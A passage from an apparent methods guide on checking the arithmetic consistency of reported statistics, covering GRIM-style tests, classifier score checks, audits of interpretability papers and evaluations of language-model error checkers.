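GRIM's arithmetic is exact, but its result depends on what the checker assumes about the data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications* collects cases in which critics got this wrong. In one, Wisman and Shrira had reported that men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic, Sakaluk, treated their attractiveness scores as one whole-number rating per person and found several impossible means. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score averaged two or three ratings. This made the effective sample size two or three times as large, and some of the means were possible.

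Age can also mislead a checker, because GRIM applies to ages recorded in completed years but not to ages calculated from dates of birth. The checker also needs to know how many decimal places a mean was rounded to, which a dropped zero can hide. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if it was rounded to one decimal place, since totals of 54 and 55 both fit, but impossible if it was 3.40 with the zero dropped.

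The commentary *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recommends stating a GRIM result conditionally, for example that a mean is inconsistent if the scores were whole numbers and the sample size is correct. This is good practice when writing to authors, because they can then say which assumption was wrong.

### Standard deviations, binary data and whole datasets

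A *standard deviation* measures how spread out the data are. It is the square root of the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) showed that whole-number data restrict both of these values too. Anaya computed the variances of very many small datasets and noticed that, for each sample size from five upwards, the digits after the decimal point follow a repeating pattern. Each variance in the pattern is possible only with certain means. A reported mean must therefore pass GRIM, the variance must belong to the pattern, and the two must be compatible.

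A little algebra explains this pattern. Suppose five whole-number ratings have a mean of 3.0 and a reported variance of 0.2. The ratings add up to 15. The variance equals the sum of the squared ratings divided by 5, minus the squared mean, so a variance of about 0.2 requires the squares to add up to 46. But a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so if the ratings add up to an odd number, their squares must too. The reported variance is therefore impossible, even though the mean is possible.

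The checker has to know whether the authors divided by *N* or *N* − 1 when they calculated the variance. Many programs use *N* − 1 for a sample. For these five ratings, a variance of 0.5 is possible with *N* − 1 but impossible with *N*. Anaya notes that GRIMMER works best when the sample and standard deviation are small and the authors report many decimal places.

DEBIT, the descriptive binary test, covers data in which every observation is 0 or 1, such as whether a model refused each request. Here the mean determines the standard deviation almost completely. For a mean *p* and a sample of *n*, it is:

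√(*p* × (1 − *p*) × *n* ÷ (*n* − 1))

scrutiny is one of the free programs that run the test. Its guide, *DEBIT*, uses the example of a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.18 from 20 observations. For that mean and sample size, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.49, so the reported numbers cannot both be right.

SPRITE tries to rebuild datasets that could have produced the printed numbers. It starts with made-up data that have the right mean, then repeatedly raises one value and lowers another, keeping the total the same, until the standard deviation also matches. *rsprite2* (Wallrich, 2023) can also handle scales that average several questions, which avoids the mistake in the dispute over smell.

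SPRITE can be especially informative when a mean is close to the end of the scale. Suppose ten people answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 6.50 and a standard deviation of 1.58, using the *N* − 1 formula. The only possible dataset is nine 7s and one 2. If the paper also reports that nobody answered below 4, its results are inconsistent. Usually many datasets fit, and SPRITE cannot be used to identify the real one. Because SPRITE searches by trial and error, a failure to find any dataset is weaker evidence of an error than a failed GRIM test.

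### Checking the scores of a classifier

Machine-learning papers often report several scores for the same test, and these constrain one another. Consider a classifier that has to pick out harmful requests from a mixture of harmful and harmless ones. Its results on a test set come down to four counts, called a *confusion matrix*:

- true positives: harmful requests that it flagged
- false negatives: harmful requests that it missed
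- true negatives: harmless requests that it left alone
- false positives: harmless requests that it flagged

*Sensitivity*, another name for recall, is the share of harmful requests the classifier flagged. *Specificity* is the share of harmless requests it did not flag, and *accuracy* is the share of all requests it classified correctly. A checker who knows how many harmful and harmless requests the test set contained can calculate all the scores from the numbers of true positives and true negatives.

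The free Python package *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) tests whether a classifier's reported scores are arithmetically possible. The user enters the scores, their rounding precision and the make-up of the test set. The package searches for a whole-number confusion matrix that would produce all of the scores at once, and reports an inconsistency if no such matrix exists. It supports 20 scores, including precision and F1, which combines precision and recall. It does not cover scores such as AUROC, which depend on how a classifier ranks the items instead of on its final labels.

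Suppose a test set has 100 positives and 200 negatives, and a paper reports a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. With ordinary rounding, the sensitivity means that exactly 80 of the 100 positives were correct. The specificity allows 179, 180 or 181 of the 200 negatives, if ties can round either way. That leaves three possible confusion matrices:

| True positives | True negatives | Correct out of 300 | Accuracy |
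|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 179 | 259 | 0.863 |
| 80 | 180 | 260 | 0.867 |
| 80 | 181 | 261 | 0.870 |

The accuracy must be between 0.863 and 0.870, so a reported 0.85 is impossible. It would require between 254 and 256 correct answers.

The authors may have reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, under the wrong name. Here that average is exactly 0.85. Or the test set may have had equal numbers of positives and negatives, in which case ordinary accuracy would also be about 0.85. A checker should consider innocent explanations like these before contacting anyone.

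The package can also miss this error because, by default, it allows for scores that were truncated instead of rounded. For scores with two decimals, it accepts true values up to 0.01 away from the reported ones, twice the usual allowance. A classifier with 79 true positives and 178 true negatives has a sensitivity of 0.79, a specificity of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.857, all within 0.01 of the reported scores, so the three scores pass as consistent under the wider allowance. With three decimals, 0.800 and 0.900 would leave only one possible matrix under either allowance, and the error would be obvious.

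Fazekas and Kovács (2023) explain how the search works in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. The simplest way is to try every combination of true positives and true negatives, of which there are 20,301 in this example. For larger test sets, the program goes through each possible number of true positives and calculates which numbers of true negatives each score would allow. The scores are inconsistent if no possible number of true positives has a whole number of true negatives that all the scores allow. This method is fast enough for test sets with millions of items.

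GRIM would be useless on a test set that large, but this method can still find errors. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of positives and negatives:

accuracy = share of positives × sensitivity + share of negatives × specificity

Even with 100,000 positives and 200,000 negatives, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, each rounded to two decimals, limit accuracy to between about 0.862 and 0.872. Accuracy also can't be higher than both sensitivity and specificity, which a reader can check at a glance.

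Kovács and Fazekas call an inconsistency found this way "indisputable". The arithmetic is indisputable, but the checker may have made a wrong assumption about the experiment, as with GRIM. Fazekas and Kovács ran into this problem when they looked at ten highly cited papers on classifying images of skin lesions. Of the seven they could test, two had no inconsistencies, three had a handful that might be typing errors, and two had more serious problems. One of the last two used an unusual weighted definition of sensitivity and specificity, and its scores were possible under that definition. Fazekas and Kovács still counted them as inconsistent with the usual meaning of the terms. This is a fair warning against comparing the scores with those in other papers, but the scores themselves may be correct.

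### Averages over several test sets

Researchers with little data often use *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, say, five parts called *folds*, train a model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each fold has been tested once. They can then average the scores from the folds or pool the counts, and the two methods can give different results. If a classifier finds 1 of 2 positives in one fold and 9 of 10 in another, the average sensitivity is 0.70, but the pooled sensitivity is 10 of 12, or 0.83.

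Pooled scores are easy to check because they can be treated as scores on one large test set. Scores averaged over folds are harder to check because each fold has its own confusion matrix. Even five folds with ten positives and ten negatives each allow more than 10 billion combinations of matrices. Fazekas and Kovács write each reported average as a pair of inequalities and use *integer linear programming*, a standard method that can find whole numbers satisfying such conditions or prove that none exist. This works for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy, but not for precision or F1, whose formulas have the unknown counts in the denominator.

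Papers often omit the number of positives in each fold and the method used to combine results across folds. For small datasets, the checker can try every possible division into folds with both methods of combining results. The scores are inconsistent with the described experiment only if none of these attempts can produce them.

Fazekas and Kovács tried this on research that predicts premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. A public dataset contains 38 recordings from premature births and 262 from others. Several teams reported almost perfect predictions from it, but other researchers rebuilt the methods of 11 papers and could not reproduce the results. The likely cause was *oversampling*, in which researchers create artificial examples of the rarer class to help the model learn, before dividing the data into folds. The model is then tested on near-copies of examples it has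 already seen. Oversampling is legitimate if researchers add the artificial examples only to the training data.

One of the 11 papers reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five folds. None of the 918 ways to divide the original 300 recordings could have produced these scores. The paper mentioned oversampling the positives to 244, but didn't make clear whether this affected the test data. Fazekas and Kovács found a division that fits the scores if there are 244 positives.

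The weighted-average formula gives the same result with far less work than rebuilding the method. With 38 positives and 262 negatives, the reported sensitivity and specificity imply a pooled accuracy of about 0.966. With 244 positives, they imply 0.9447, which matches the printed value exactly. Neither calculation proves how the printed value was produced, but the match is hard to dismiss.

### The retinal-vessel case

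*A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), the largest application, came before the package. It examined research on programs that find blood vessels in photographs of the back of the eye by classifying every pixel as vessel or not. Most researchers tested these programs on the same 20 images from the DRIVE dataset and ranked them by score, so the comparison looked fair.

The photographs show a bright disc inside a dark rectangular frame. Some researchers scored only the pixels inside the disc, while others scored the whole image, and papers usually did not say which. The dark border makes up about 31% of the pixels and contains no vessels, so almost any program classifies it correctly. Including it adds many true negatives, which raises accuracy and specificity but leaves sensitivity unchanged.

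Including the border can raise a program's accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points without the program finding any more vessels, which is enough to matter for a ranking. The same vessel markings have an accuracy of 0.9473 inside the disc and 0.9636 over the whole image, because the border makes up 31% of the image and all of it is scored as correct (0.69 × 0.9473 + 0.31 = 0.9636).

The two ways of scoring involve different numbers of negatives, so the reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity usually fit only one of them. Fazekas and Kovács analysed more than 100 papers and found that about 30% of the scores fitted neither, perhaps because of typing errors or some other unreported choice. The rest fitted exactly one. Most of the papers ranked programs by scores that were not directly comparable.

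The numbers in many of these papers may all be correct. A team that scored the whole image could report its results correctly and still mislead readers by listing them beside results for the disc alone. The papers left out the denominator, but the scores were precise enough to recover it. *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* could then remove the border from the inflated scores and rank the programs again on the same basis.

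## Arithmetic checks for interpretability papers

Interpretability papers rarely print the complete significance tests that statcheck needs, or the averages of whole-number ratings that GRIM was built for. They mostly print ratios, shares and overlaps. Each of these has a formula, so a checker can recompute the result if the paper also gives the numbers that went into it. Even without those numbers, some results are impossible. (In the table, *ablated* means that the researchers disabled the relevant part of the model.)

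| Reported number | What it must obey |
|---|---|
| Normalised faithfulness of a circuit | (circuit − fully ablated model) ÷ (full model − fully ablated model) |
| Loss recovered by a sparse autoencoder | (ablated loss − loss with autoencoder) ÷ (ablated loss − normal loss) |
| Average number of active features | Equals the sum of every feature's activation rate |
| Share of dead features | A whole number ÷ the dictionary size |
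| Probe accuracy | A whole number ÷ the test-set size |
| Circuit error (share of inputs where circuit and full model answer differently) | At least the gap between their accuracies |
| Jaccard similarity of two circuits | Shared edges ÷ edges in either circuit, and at most the smaller size ÷ the larger |

### Faithfulness

In the earlier example, logit differences of 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the ablated model and 2.5 for the circuit gave a faithfulness of 0.80. Because those inputs are rounded, the true value could be as low as (2.45 − 0.55) ÷ (3.05 − 0.55), or 0.76, and as high as 0.84. A checker should accept anything in that range and question a reported 0.70.

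The faithfulness check detects few errors when the full and ablated models score almost the same. If the full model scores 0.7, the ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 0.6, each rounded to one decimal place, the faithfulness could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

A checker also has to find out which formula the authors used. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the normalised formula in the table. Wang and colleagues, in their study of GPT-2 Small, simply divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses a third version:

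faithfulness = 1 − |full model − circuit| ÷ full model

If the circuit in the example scored 3.5 instead of 2.5, its faithfulness would be 1.20 by the first formula, 1.17 by the second and 0.83 by the third. The third formula can never give a value above 1 when the full model's score is positive, so a reported faithfulness of 1.17 would be an error in a paper that uses it but could be correct in a paper that uses either of the others.

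*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 and describes this as a logit difference "over 300% higher than the full model's". A logit difference 3.48 times as large would be 248% higher, but normalised faithfulness equals the ratio of the two logit differences only if the ablated model's logit difference is zero. If the ablated model's logit difference were negative and more than about a fifth the size of the full model's, "over 300% higher" could be right. The wording is probably loose, but a checker would need the ablated model's logit difference to be sure.

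The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 2 and 1.5. The circuit's average is 70% of the full model's, but the separate percentages are 50% and 150%, which average 100%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried both orders on Wang and colleagues' circuit, whose published figure was 87%. Averaging the separate percentages gave substantially higher results. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, because the denominator for a single prompt can be close to zero.

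*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) averages over prompts in this second way. Readers cannot recompute such a figure from average scores, so a mismatch between the two would not show an error.

Readers can check some summary scores against each other without the raw data. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it as a curve. They report the area under the curve (CPR) and the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1 (CMD). CMD therefore can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, apart from rounding and a narrow strip at the left edge of the plot. For example, a method with a CPR of 0.70 must have a CMD of at least about 0.30. If its faithfulness never rises above 1, the CMD must be almost exactly 0.30.

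### Sparse autoencoders

*Loss* measures how badly a language model predicts the next word. To calculate loss recovered, researchers compare the model's loss with its original activations, with the autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and with zeros in their place. *SAEBench* (2025) and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) write the formula differently, but the two versions are algebraically equivalent.

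If a model's loss is 3.00 normally, 3.14 with the autoencoder and 10.00 with ablation, the autoencoder recovers 6.86 of the 7.00 that ablation adds, or 98%. A reported 99% would be inconsistent with these losses because it requires a loss of about 3.07 with the autoencoder. The percentage also depends heavily on the ablated loss. If that were 5.00 instead of 10.00, the same autoencoder would recover only 93%. Readers can't recompute the percentage if a paper omits the three losses.

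The average number of features active per input must be at least the sum of the activation frequencies a paper lists for individual features. If a paper lists ten features that are each active on half of all inputs, at least five features must be active on an average input.

The number of dead features must be a whole number, but dictionaries are so large that this rarely exposes an error in a reported percentage. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, each one is 0.0061% of the total, so every percentage with two decimals is possible. Three decimals are enough to rule out some values. A reported 0.010% is impossible because one dead feature is 0.006% and two are 0.012%. Reporting the count is much better. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 in any training run at the recorded checkpoints.

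A count of dead features also needs a time window. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* counts a feature as dead if the autoencoder selected it on none of the last 10 million activations. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a window of 10,000 training steps, which covers 10 to 50 million tokens, and also logs the share of features that are silent within a single batch. The share for the window can't be higher than the share for any batch inside it, because a feature silent throughout the window is silent in every batch. If a paper reports a higher share for the window than for one of its batches, its author may have swapped the two labels.

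The same paper defines a recovery rate as the share of previously dead features that became active again. The denominator may be tiny. With three previously dead features, the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

### Accuracies and overlaps

GRIM applies directly to probe accuracy and to any other score based on a count of correct answers. With 250 test sentences, for example, an accuracy of 91.3% is impossible.

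*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) defines circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. The accuracies of the circuit and the model set a lower and an upper limit on this error. Suppose the full model is right 92% of the time and the circuit 80%. They must disagree on at least 12% of inputs to produce that gap in accuracy. If each input has only one right answer, they can disagree on at most 28%, because they agree whenever both are right. The paper also reports the mean, variance and *coefficient of variation* of the circuit error. The coefficient of variation is the square root of the variance divided by the mean, so any two of these numbers give the third.

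*Jaccard similarity* measures the overlap between two circuits, usually by comparing their *edges*, the connections between components. It is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. A circuit with 200 edges and one with 500 can share at most 200, so their similarity is at most 200/500, or 0.40, and a reported 0.45 would be impossible. A likely mistake is to divide by the size of one circuit instead. Two 200-edge circuits that share 100 edges have a similarity of 100/300, or 0.33, but dividing by 200 would give 0.50.

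### A short check of a sparse-autoencoder paper

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests which of 512 features carry information about whether a film review is positive. The method gives each feature a score, *W*, and selects those scoring at least 0.158.

Several of Enkhbayar's numbers are consistent with each other. The 129 selected features are 25.2% of 512, as printed. They have a mean *W* of 0.363 and the other 383 have a mean of 0.011, so the overall mean should be (129 × 0.363 + 383 × 0.011) ÷ 512 = 0.100, which matches the reported value.

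Enkhbayar reports a Cohen's *d* of 1.79. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by a typical standard deviation, and the two groups here have standard deviations of 0.263 and 0.089. Weighting the groups equally gives the reported 1.79, but weighting them by size, which is the usual practice, gives 2.31. Both conventions exist, so not stating which one was used is an omission rather than an error.

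Three other statements do conflict:

- The text gives activation rates of 26–74% for the top ten features, but the table beside it includes rates of 5.2% and 6.5%. (A later passage has 5–74%, which fits.)
- Enkhbayar attributes a classifier's accuracy of 77.4% to the selected features in one place, to all 512 in another, and in a third to the 512 together with artificial copies of them.
- The autoencoder has 32,768 features and, according to the paper, an expansion factor of 8. That would require activations of length 4,096. The model, Pythia-70M, has activations of length 512, so the factor should be 64.

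The confusion over accuracy matters most, because a reader can't tell whether the classifier Enkhbayar trained reached 77.4% with only 129 features or with all of them. Needing only 129 would be better evidence for the method. Finding the wrong expansion factor took one fact from outside the paper, the size of a public model, which anyone can look up.

### A full audit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a circuit-finding library on GPT-2 Small under thousands of combinations of settings and found that the resulting explanation often changed. The paper is good practice for arithmetic checks because Mahale gives the counts behind most of the results.

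Mahale reports 32,491 possible edges for GPT-2 Small. The model has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, so each block adds 13 components that can send information onwards. The model's input is one more source. Counting blocks from 0, block *b* has 1 + 13*b* sources before it, which adds up to 870 over all 12 blocks.

Each attention head has three separate inputs, so the heads receive 870 × 12 × 3 = 31,320 edges. Each MLP has one input but also receives from the 12 heads in its own block, so the MLPs receive 870 + 12 × 12 = 1,014 edges. The model's output receives from the original input and all 156 components, adding 157 edges. The total is 32,491, which matches the printed figure.

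**The number of specifications.** Mahale used seven ways of ablating components. Five require a choice among four kinds of altered input and two do not, which gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Multiplying by seven circuit-finding methods, two prompt styles and five random seeds gives 1,540 runs. Each run has four metrics and three thresholds, for 18,480 specifications. One circuit-finding method always crashed, which removes a seventh of them and leaves 15,840. These totals all match the reported ones.

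Many of the remaining specifications produced no circuit. The counts for each metric are:

| Metric | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 13 | 3,960 |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 2,493 | 3,960 |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 2,690 | 3,960 |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 3,083 | 3,960 |
| All | 7,561 | 8,279 | 15,840 |

Every row adds up to a quarter of 15,840, as it should with four metrics. Mahale prints the overall totals too, and they agree.

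**The flip rate.** This is the paper's main result, the probability that two different specifications lead to different explanations. Mahale sorts the explanations into nine classes and reports a flip rate of 0.7316. If *n* is the number of specifications in a class and *N* the number in all classes, the formula is:

flip rate = 1 − (sum of *n* × (*n* − 1)) ÷ (*N* × (*N* − 1))

The nine counts (3,107, 2,153, 657, 489, 477, 283, 269, 90 and 36) add up to 7,561, the number of specifications kept. The sum in the formula is 15,341,442. Dividing it by 7,561 × 7,560 = 57,161,160 gives 0.2684, so the flip rate is 1 − 0.2684 = 0.7316. Half of 57,161,160 is 28,580,580, which matches the number of pairs Mahale reports.

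The same counts allow a second check. Each class combines a part of the model (early, middle or late layers) with a size. Ignoring size leaves three classes, with 3,620, 642 and 3,299 specifications. These counts give a flip rate of 0.5733, which again matches the printed value.

Mahale reports a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.1396 between circuits but doesn't print the circuits, so an outsider can't recompute it from the paper. The number of circuits of each size still limits how high the mean can be. If every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one, and all circuits of the same size were identical, the mean would be 0.29. The reported value is below that limit, so it is possible. The limit also shows that much of the low overlap comes from comparing circuits of 10 edges with circuits of 10,000.

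Mahale describes the overlap as about 45 times what chance would produce. The division is correct, but the mean overlap covers circuits of every size, while the chance value is for two circuits of 200 edges. The median overlap of 0.04 is about 13 times that chance value.

**Mismatches.** Three small ones remain:

- In a caption about fixing one setting at a time, Mahale gives group sizes of 1,512 to 2,520. The groups for the four metrics actually range from 877 to 3,947. Since 1,512 is a fifth of 7,561 and 2,520 is a third, these may be average sizes for settings with five and three options.
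- Another caption places all the instability "below 2,000 edges", but the row for exactly 2,000 edges has a flip rate of 0.5714. "Up to 2,000" would be correct.
- For randomly drawn circuits, the flip rates at each size combine to 0.4228, while the paper has 0.4230. Rounding can't quite explain the gap. But Mahale estimated these rates by simulation, and the overall figure may average the simulations in a different order.

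None of the three affects a conclusion, and the third may not be an error. The first two remained even though Mahale had generated the tables directly from the stored results and run a script to check every number in the manuscript against those results. The numbers in the tables are correct, but the sentences about them contain mistakes. A script that looks up each number separately would not detect that "below" should be "up to".

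### How much of a typical paper is checkable

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark paper offers more material for checking than most papers. It is well known, appeared at a major conference and has public data and code. Five of its tables contain 216 scores: 108 accuracies, 97 CMD scores and 11 AUROCs.

GRIM can test 44 of these, about a fifth. They are accuracies on a 50-question multiple-choice test, so each must be a multiple of 0.02, and all 44 are. A random error in any one of them would have had about a 50% chance of being caught. The other test sets have at least 586 questions, which is too many for GRIM to check accuracies reported to two decimals.

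A weaker check covers some of the rest. Mueller and colleagues report certain accuracies twice, once when the model can write any answer and once when it has to choose from the options. The second accuracy can't be lower than the first, and it isn't in any of the 16 pairs.

The table of CMD scores, the main results for circuits, has no raw logit differences, so a reader can only compare the scores with the CPR scores. The dataset sizes are easier to check. The multiple-choice questions add up to the stated 260. For the task with sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, the text describes 40,000 examples in four sets of 10,000, but the table adds up to 22,000 because it has only 1,000 in each of the two test sets. The authors may have used a sample of what they generated.

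The paper by Miller and colleagues is also widely cited and has even less to recompute. Its main results are charts of how faithfulness changes with the method. The main text has one p-value, 0.00001 from a *t*-test, without the test statistic or degrees of freedom. A checker can still compare the text's claim that seven earlier studies each used a different combination of methods with the paper's table, which confirms it.

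Statcheck would find nothing to test in the main text of Miller and colleagues' paper, or in the papers by Enkhbayar and Mahale. This seems normal for the field. Méloux and colleagues write that researchers rarely report uncertainty estimates for circuits, and *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research automatically, reports that missing statistical significance is the most common consistency failure. Security research has a similar, perhaps milder, problem. Groß found that nearly two thirds of the security papers that reported p-values contained no complete test.

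The checkable share ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, depending mainly on whether the authors print counts and raw scores. A handful of papers is too few to estimate a rate for the field. As a rough guess, a checker should expect something closer to the fifth found in the benchmark than to Mahale's nearly complete record, and even that fifth depended on one test set being unusually small.

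### The missing prevalence study

Nobody appears to have measured how often interpretability papers contain numerical errors. The closest work is *Position*, which audited first 10 and then 30 interpretability papers for unstated assumptions rather than arithmetic errors. *Position* chose the first 10 papers deliberately and warns against reading the results as a prevalence estimate.

*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) is a better model, from another part of machine learning. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues checked 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They tried to rebuild the confusion matrix behind each of 2,456 results, then applied six rules, such as requiring the recomputed scores to match the printed ones to within 0.05. They found 262 inconsistent results (10.7%) and could not check another 715 (29.1%), so 15% of the results they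 could check were inconsistent.

Twenty-two of the 49 papers contained at least one error. The 22 include seven that ran many significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, which is a flaw in the analysis, not an inconsistency. Sixteen papers had inconsistent confusion matrices.

(This study contains inconsistencies of its own. The text gives the number of uncheckable results as 823 in one place, while the table has 715. The authors also write that 22 of 35 papers had errors, where 35 is the number with checkable matrices. Their table shows only 19 errors among those 35 papers. The other three papers with errors are among the 14 whose matrices they could not check.)

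A similar study of interpretability could start with a random sample of papers from the main machine-learning conferences, with enough papers on circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders to compare the three topics. Before looking at any paper, the researchers would decide which relations to test and how much rounding to allow. They would need to read appendices as well as the main text, because appendices often contain the denominators. The coders for the 30 papers in *Position* worked only from abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue.

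Two people should extract the numbers independently because they may disagree about which formula or denominator applies, though they are unlikely to disagree much about the arithmetic. The coders in *Position* agreed poorly on whether papers had partly disclosed their assumptions, with a chance-corrected score of only 0.26 out of 1. One coder might have counted an informal remark about limitations when the other did not. Coders could also disagree about how to read a vague description of how faithfulness was averaged, so the study should publish its rules for such cases and its level of agreement.

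The researchers would then label each number consistent, inconsistent or uncheckable. They should report the share in each category both by number and by paper, since one long paper can dominate the shares by number. In Shepperd and colleagues' sample, a single paper supplied 751 of the 2,456 results. The researchers should also ask authors about each apparent error before counting it as confirmed, because many will turn out to come from unusual formulas or missing details, as with the effect size in Enkhbayar's paper.

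The sample would have to be fairly large. If 20% of papers had an inconsistency, a random sample of 200 would estimate that rate to within about 5.5 percentage points. If only half of the sampled papers reported enough numbers to check, the margin would grow to about 8 points, and the estimate would apply only to such papers.

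## Using language models to find errors in papers

Statcheck skips a result if the author typed a semicolon instead of a comma, and GRIM only works once someone has picked out a mean and its sample size. A language model can read a paper in almost any format and compare any part of it with any other. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics paper whose main text gives 500 optimisation steps, while a table five pages later gives 1,000. A rule-based program would be unlikely to catch this, because it would first have to identify the two numbers as values of the same quantity.

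Language models are less reliable than Statcheck, which gives the same answer every time and whose false alarms have a few known causes. A language model may misread a formula, miss an error that it caught on an earlier run, or report one that isn't there. Someone therefore has to check each flag before treating it as an error.

### How one checker works

Bianchi and colleagues built their checker mainly on GPT-5, an OpenAI model. It has four main steps:

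1. A first model reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. Its instructions rule out matters of opinion, such as novelty or the choice of experiments.
2. A second model double-checks each item and removes the ones it judges to be false alarms.
3. The second model also labels a mistake "substantive" if it could change a result, alter how readers interpret the findings, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. An invalid proof would qualify, but a reference to the wrong figure would not.
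4. A third model proposes a correction, or answers "No immediate fix" if the problem is hard to resolve or would take substantial rewriting.

The second step should raise precision but may lower recall, because the filter can also remove real errors. The whole process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

The checker found some serious mistakes of a kind that Statcheck and GRIM cannot find. In one ICLR paper, it flagged a step in the proof of a theorem about graph neural networks, and a human reviewer then constructed a counterexample showing that the theorem itself was false. In a paper on optimal control, one mistake invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

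### What it found in 2,500 papers

Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on a random sample of papers from ICLR, NeurIPS (another large machine-learning conference) and the journal TMLR:

| Venue | Papers | Flags per paper | Papers with a "substantive" flag | Flags per paper, first and last years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 (2018), 5.2 (2025) |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 (2021), 5.9 (2025) |
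| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 (2022–23), 5.5 (2025) |

Overall, the papers averaged 4.66 flags each, and 2,481 of the 2,500 (99.2%) had at least one. More than half of the flags (54.0%) concerned mathematics. Only 9.3%, or about 0.4 per paper, concerned tables or figures, the category closest to the errors discussed in earlier sections.

These figures count flags, although Bianchi and colleagues describe them as counts of mistakes. A high share of flagged papers is weak evidence of errors by itself, because some models flag almost every paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that one open model, Gemma 3 27B, flagged "clear errors" in almost all of the published articles it was given. The number of flagged errors depended much more on the model than on the journal.

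The better evidence comes from human annotators, who checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The other 53 were false, or 0.9 per paper. Someone using the checker on one of these papers would have about five flags to sort through, four of them real, which is a reasonable amount of work. Across all 2,500 papers, the same precision would mean nearly 2,000 false flags, so publishing the flags unchecked would wrongly accuse many authors of errors.

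The false flags that Bianchi and colleagues describe had fairly simple causes. One paper used the letter *Z* for a quantity that usually has a different symbol, and the checker ignored the paper's definition. In another, the PDF-to-text software lost a square root sign, so a correct formula looked wrong. In a third, the checker misread the indentation of an algorithm.

### How far to trust these figures

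The paper's own authors built the tool and judged whether its flags were correct. They do not report how often two annotators agreed. This omission matters little for a wrong derivative, which anyone can verify, but it matters more for the 31.4% of flags that concerned the text. That category includes "logically imprecise" explanations, and people can disagree about how precise an explanation has to be.

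Bianchi and colleagues also drew the 60 papers only from those with at least one substantive flag, about 27% of the 2,500, so they were not a random sample of the whole set. Nobody measured precision for the other 73%. It could be lower there, or it could be higher, because some papers may have received their substantive flag from a false alarm about a theorem.

The checker's severity label is useful but imperfect. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the annotators judged 86 substantive and the checker labeled 76 substantive, with 62 in both groups. A reader who looked only at flags labeled substantive would have missed 24 of the 86.

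The rise over the years is partly due to longer papers. NeurIPS only began requiring authors to put appendices in the main PDF in 2024–2025, which gave the checker more pages to check. When Bianchi and colleagues reran it on just the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, the number of flags still rose. They did not repeat this for ICLR or TMLR, and they do not report precision by year. Papers may well be getting more error-prone, but some of the increase could come from false flags.

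(The abstract also contains an error of the kind the checker looks for. Out of 240 confirmed mistakes, the checker proposed fixes for 207, and 157 of these were correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes but only 65.4% of the mistakes. The abstract gives 75.8% as the share of mistakes.)

### How many errors a model misses

To estimate recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them on average over three runs. It did best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

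If this recall and the 83.2% precision applied to all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes, of which about 3.9 were flagged. But planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, which authors and peer reviewers have already missed. All five papers also appeared before GPT-5's training data ended, so the model may have seen the correct versions.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, set a much harder test. They used two language models to plant errors that undermine a central claim in papers from ICML, another machine-learning conference, which gave them 713 flawed papers. Five models then had to return up to ten suspicious passages from each paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best:

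| Passages checked | Papers in which GPT-5 had found the planted error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 19.2% |
| 6 | 30.0% |
| 10 | 39.1% |

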